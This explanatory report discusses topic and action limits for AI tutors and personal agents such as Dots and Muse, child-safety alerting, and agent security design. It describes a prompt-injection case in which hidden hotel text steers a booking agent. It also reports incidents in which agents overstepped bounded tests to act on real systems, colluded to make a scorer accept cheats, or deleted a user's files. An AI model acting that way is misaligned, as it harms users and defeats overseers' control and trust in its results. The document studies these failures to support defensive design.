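How much a single failure matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Under New York's law, a tutor might lose its exemption by answering one question about sharks, but that answer would not make a pupil emotionally dependent. The invented fifteen-year-old became attached over about two thousand messages, and she would have been less likely to do so if the tutor had turned away 95 per cent of her personal remarks. For emotional dependence, the share of personal conversation that the chatbot engages in is therefore a better measure than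 the chance of at least one failure.

Operators can reduce failures by combining a classifier with a model that declines off-topic requests. If the classifier misses 1 per cent of these requests and the model answers 1.62 per cent of those that reach it, about 0.016 per cent get through. Over 50 off-topic requests, the chance of at least one failure falls from 56 per cent with the model alone to less than 1 per cent. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a subtle change of subject that gets past the classifier may also be one that the model fails to decline. A classifier that checks each message separately is, however, unaffected by the model's earlier mistakes.

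### When a child discloses danger

An operator should accept many unnecessary alerts to avoid missing one message like the one about question 6. A tutor that wrongly refuses that message may leave a child with someone who hits her, whereas wrongly answering the shark question only wastes a minute of homework time.

The girl may tell a homework chatbot about the danger before she tells any adult. Studies reviewed by Saha and colleagues reported that some pupils asked AI instead of classmates, and that quieter pupils asked their teachers even less. The girl may also find it easier to mention her stepfather in passing, as a reason for needing help, than to raise the subject with a teacher.

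A common defence against manipulation makes matters worse. People sometimes attach a forbidden request to a permitted one, so OffTopicEval's prompts tell the chatbots to ignore the unrelated part. For example, the travel chatbot is told to "ignore the irrelevant part and answer only the travel-related request". A fractions tutor with a similar instruction might explain question 6 and ignore what the student said about a stepfather.

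One of the 21 prompts takes a better approach. It bars a chatbot that helps patients prepare for medical appointments from diagnosing anything. But it also includes a reply for someone with constant chest pain, telling them to call emergency services or go to the nearest emergency department. A homework tutor's prompt could include similar replies for violence at home, abuse and suicidal thoughts.

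However, an instruction alone is not very reliable. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on 182 requests that required the chatbot to stop its usual work and send the user elsewhere, such as to a human team. The models got between 17 and 53 per cent of these wrong. The requests concerned business matters, so the error rates may differ for children who disclose that they are in danger.

A safer design checks messages for danger with a content filter before running the topic classifier. A message that suggests danger then goes to a person, whether or not it is about fractions, before the classifier can block it.

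The operator also has to decide who receives the message. Alerting parents, as ChatGPT for Teens does, could put this girl in more danger, since the stepfather might read the alert. A school could instead send the alert to the staff member responsible for child protection. At eleven at night that person is probably asleep, so the tutor should also show an emergency number and a helpline immediately. It should tell the girl who will see her message, because she may stop confiding in anyone if a teacher brings it up unexpectedly the next day.

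Too many false alarms could overwhelm the staff. Suppose a school's 1,000 pupils each send the tutor 20 messages a week. If the danger check wrongly flags 1 per cent of these messages, someone has to read about 200 harmless messages a week, many of them jokes or quotations from set books. At 0.1 per cent the number is 20, which one person could manage. A school that can't get the rate that low could have a second, more careful model review the flagged messages first, but that model might dismiss a real disclosure.

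Little is known about how well such arrangements protect children. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had built few of the safeguards they proposed and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. A school could start by having staff send the tutor invented disclosures at different times of day, some hidden in homework questions, and record how long a person takes to reply.

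## Whether limits on conversation carry over to AI agents

Limiting what an AI agent may discuss does not necessarily limit what it does. If a chatbot built to teach fractions strays from its task, it produces text that someone can ignore. An agent that strays can send an email, pay for a hotel or delete a file, and its user may find out only afterwards. Companies therefore have at least as much reason to narrow an agent's purpose as a chatbot's.

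A topic limit restricts the subjects a system may deal with. An action limit restricts which accounts it can open, whether it can change what it finds there, how much it can spend and what information it can pass on. A chatbot that only produces text needs few action limits, but an agent needs them because it can do a lot of damage while staying within its topic limit.

### An agent that stays on the subject of travel

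In a hypothetical example, a woman asks her agent to book three nights in Lisbon for under $600. The agent's operator has instructed it to handle only travel, and a topic classifier checks every request. The agent can use her email, calendar and payment card.

The agent searches the user's email for a hotel loyalty number and, while doing so, reads messages from her doctor about a recent operation. One hotel's web page contains hidden instructions for AI agents to book the best suite, so the agent books it for $1,900. In the booking form's comments field, the agent asks for a quiet room and explains that she is recovering from surgery.

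The classifier would have blocked nothing, because every step was part of booking a hotel. Three limits on the agent's actions would have prevented the three results.

| What the agent did | Limit that would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Read the doctor's messages | Permission limit: no access to email, or access only to a folder of travel confirmations |
| Spent $1,900 | Spending limit: the payment system refuses any total above $600 |
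| Told the hotel about the surgery | Data limit: the agent can send only a name, dates and contact details |

Each limit has a drawback for her. The agent can't read her email, so it has to ask her for the loyalty number. The spending limit rules out a $610 room she would have been happy to take, and because of the data limit, she has to ask for a quiet room herself.

Hidden text of this kind is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in a language model's input to make it depart from its intended behaviour. The example is adapted from Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), who warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a hotel description could contain instructions for a booking assistant to choose an expensive suite or put the user's data in the comments field. They considered adding a topic classifier but concluded that the agent would remain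 just as vulnerable whenever the request really was about booking.

Mixed requests can also get past a topic classifier. A customer could ask a restaurant's assistant to book a table for six and, in the same message, to list the allergies other customers have recorded. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the agent no more access than the customer has, so that it cannot reveal other customers' allergies. They also suggest letting a booking assistant check which hours are free without seeing the descriptions of calendar events, where somebody could have planted an instruction.

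Like content filters, limits on an agent's actions can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose an agent may spend up to $20 per purchase without asking. Thirty purchases of $19 come to $570, and none of them requires approval. A weekly spending cap would stop this, just as a daily time cap limits a long series of individually harmless chats.

### The case for narrow agents

The best argument for carrying scope limits over to agents is that ordinary code can enforce many of the important ones. A payment system that rejects totals above $600 will do so no matter how the agent words its request or how far its persona has drifted. Topic limits on chatbots are much less reliable. In OffTopicEval, some models answered more than 90 per cent of disguised off-topic requests.

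A narrow purpose makes it practical to set strict limits on an agent's actions. An agent that books travel needs a few search tools and one way to pay. A general-purpose agent might need almost any account or tool, so its operator can't rule out much in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model. They argue that agents built for one application can offer some guarantees if the surrounding system makes certain actions impossible. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

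They describe six designs that apply this principle. The strictest is the action-selector pattern, in which the model works as a translator between the user and a fixed menu:

1. The designer writes a list of permitted actions, such as "show my next booking" or "list hotels in this city below this price".
2. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the model picks the matching action.
3. Ordinary software carries out the action and shows the result to the user, without passing it back to the model.

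The model never processes the hotel's web page, so hidden text on the page can't influence it. But the model can't compare reviews to find the quietest hotel, or help with anything the designer didn't foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that, in a similar assistant for managing files, this pattern loses most of the benefit of using a language model.

The plan-then-execute pattern is more flexible. The agent writes a fixed list of steps before it looks at any outside material, then follows the list. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another step, such as deleting the inbox.

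This agent loses the ability to change its plan as it works. If every hotel in Lisbon under $600 is full, a good human travel agent would try a nearby town. The AI agent has to stop and ask, unless its plan already included what to do if the hotels were full.

Under this guarantee, hidden text can't change which steps the agent takes, but it can change their content, such as the wording of the email to the boss. In the Lisbon example, it could still steer the agent towards a more expensive hotel, so the woman would need the spending limit as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model with no tools assess each hotel. If that model can return only a score from 1 to 10, a dishonest hotel can raise its score to 10 but can't make the agent open an email.

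These designs protect mainly against other people's instructions. An agent that writes its own plan could decide at the start that searching all of the woman's email is a sensible way to find a loyalty number. Only a permission limit prevents that, because it applies no matter why the agent wants access.

Some companies already sell narrow agents of this kind. OpenAI's Presence, for example, lets businesses give each agent a specific job, such as resolving billing problems, and only the knowledge and system access it needs for that job. The business decides which actions need approval and when a person should take over. This arrangement is sensible, but OpenAI's description comes from a product announcement and is not evidence of how often agents stay within these limits.

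### An older dispute about tools and agents

The idea of making AI safer by keeping it narrow or passive is older than today's chatbots. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps, calculating a route and leaving the driving to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied that this is less safe than it seems, since people may be unable to judge a complicated plan before they follow it. The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outcompete tools because a system that can act on its own is more useful than one that has to wait for a person.

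In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a version of the idea for very capable systems. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of one agent pursuing broad goals over a long period. For example, a travel service would stop after booking a hotel.

Commercial products have so far matched Branwen's prediction more closely than Karnofsky's hopes. Companies sell narrow agents to businesses, but the personal agents they launched in 2026 are general-purpose, act on the user's behalf and keep working between conversations.

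### Agents that overstepped bounded tasks

The strongest evidence against relying on a narrow task as a safeguard comes from incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026, in which agents working on bounded cybersecurity tests acted on real systems outside the tests.

METR, an independent evaluator, investigated OpenAI's incident in August 2026 with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent days working together to get the test's scoring system to accept cheats. Anthropic concluded in September that its models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Together, the two investigations show that giving an agent a narrow task does not limit the means it will use to complete the task or score well on it.

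This is the same problem as in the travel example, with much higher stakes. A monitor that checked only whether Anthropic's models were working on their assigned exercise would have reported that they were.

The incidents also support action limits. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a misconfigured limit gives no protection, and an agent's instructions can't make up for that. All four of Anthropic's test prompts included the false statement that the model had no internet access. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board even though they were in separate sandboxes. Operators therefore need to test a limit before relying on it, preferably by having someone try to get past it.

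Anthropic has since measured how often its models exceed their authority, using a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

These rates don't measure how often a personal agent will exceed its user's wishes. The exercise left the model no legitimate way to succeed, whereas an agent booking a hotel usually has several. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better on a real system. They might also have behaved worse, since Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to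 carry out a cyberattack and the company's usual safeguards are running.

Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it had already identified, which involved seven runs in total. This suggests that serious cases were rare in its own testing and training. But most of those transcripts were not of people asking an agent to manage their email, so dividing seven by 481 million would not give the risk to a user.

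Telling an agent clearly what it is authorised to do seems to help. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of Claude Opus 4.7's transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. An operator should therefore tell an agent what is off limits and also block it in code.

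Agents have overstepped outside laboratories too. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. This one account shows that an agent can do harm without an attacker or a cybersecurity exercise, though not how common such accidents are. Read-only access to her files would have prevented the deletion.

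### How Dots and Muse limit action

OpenAI and Meta both sell personal agents that combine conversation, memory and action. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can take standing assignments. A Dot assigned to watch an internet bill, for instance, can flag a price rise and look for a better deal while the app is closed (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots will soon have their own email addresses. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a Dot might find that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and request a refund once the user approves.

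A Dot's spending is under fairly tight control for now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the user's card details. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with, for instance, a fingerprint. The woman in the Lisbon example would have seen the $1,900 before paying it. But Steele also reports that OpenAI wants agents to have more control over purchases eventually, so this limit may loosen as users get used to the system.

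Meta's agent, Muse, acts on the outside world through a separate system called Sentinel, which allows each proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service, and they can restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. The woman could let Muse use her email for this booking only and withdraw access when she gets home. This is close to what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend, except that Muse is a general-purpose agent, so its safety depends on each user choosing sensible permissions.

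Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because people tire of giving it. Meta executives told Axios that users who have to approve every small action may start doing so reflexively. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

An agent can be safer if it asks for approval less often. In a hypothetical week, an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them risky. If it asks about all 100 and its user reads only one request in five carefully, she properly checks about 2 of the risky ones. If it asks only about the actions it classes as risky and she reads all of those requests carefully, she checks 9 of the 10 even if it wrongly classes one as safe. Muse takes this approach, asking for approval of more sensitive actions but proceeding with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

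Businesses that agents deal with also set limits. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. This protects Resy from large numbers of automated requests, but it does not protect a user's email.

### Age rules for personal agents

Both companies apply the simplest scope limit to minors by withholding the product. On the personal plans, Plus and Pro, Dots are for users aged 18 and over, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Muse has the same minimum age. Teenagers therefore avoid the risks but also lose useful help with errands, and neither company has to decide which actions are suitable for a fifteen-year-old.

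These rules depend on accurate age checks, and ChatGPT's did not catch the false ages given by testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute. A teenager who registered as an adult would still need a paid subscription to get a Dot, so a parent who sees the card statement might notice. Muse has a free tier, so money is less of an obstacle.

Muse may also appeal to children. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* points out that Meta calls it a productivity assistant for adults but has made it look like a customisable toy. Meta is also planning Muse Charm, a keychain companion in the style of the Tamagotchi, the 1990s electronic pet. Child-safety campaigners told TechRadar that the two products create severe risks for children and teenagers. Their warning is a prediction, not a finding of harm, but a toy-like design is an odd choice for a product that minors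 are not supposed to use.

### Whether one product can be both tool and companion

A personal agent is hard to classify as a tool or a companion, even when only adults use it. People can name their Muse, create an avatar for it and choose how it communicates. According to ABC News, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written that everyone's agent will work around the clock to improve their "relationships, health, career, finances" and more. If an agent's tasks include improving someone's relationships, limiting it to its tasks will not keep it out of their emotional life.

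In another invented example, a man asks his agent to help him make up with his sister. It drafts a message, reminds him of her birthday and asks a week later how the phone call went. He tells it about the call and the childhood quarrel behind it, and after two months he is confiding in it every night. The agent has kept to the task he gave it, and there was no single moment when it changed from a tool into a companion.

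A conversation with an AI can do more harm when the AI can also act. Some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. A chatbot user has to copy and send the message himself, which gives him a moment to reconsider. If he has given an agent standing permission to send email, it could send an angry message to his sister before he has calmed down. Requiring him to approve every personal message would give him that moment again.

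A Dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, which could include things the user told the chatbot in distress. That may help it plan a restful holiday, but it also means an agent with access to email and web forms may know about the user's panic attack or divorce. A company could keep separate memories for personal conversation and errands, and let the user decide what passes between them. The agent would then be more private but less helpful, since it might book a crowded hotel for someone who had told only the chatbot that crowds frighten her.

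A single product can allow some actions and block others because software can check each action as it comes up. Software has no similar point at which to check whether a conversation has moved from a task to companionship. Companies can instead restrict how the agent behaves throughout, as OpenAI's rules on simulated feelings do for teenagers using ChatGPT. Such rules would not stop an agent from booking a hotel, but limits on actions can't replace them. In the invented case of the fifteen-year-old, the older friend harmed her through conversation alone, without access to her email or money.

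New York's law also regulates behaviour, and its definition of an AI companion appears broad enough to include Dots and Muse. An age limit of 18 would not by itself exempt them, because the restrictions apply to every user in the state unless the company has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. A user's word that she is an adult is not enough. For example, a New Yorker might tell her Dot in January that she uses a wheelchair and ask it in March to book a hotel. If OpenAI has not established her age by an approved method, the Dot is not allowed to use what she told it in January, so she will have to mention the wheelchair again or risk getting an inaccessible room.
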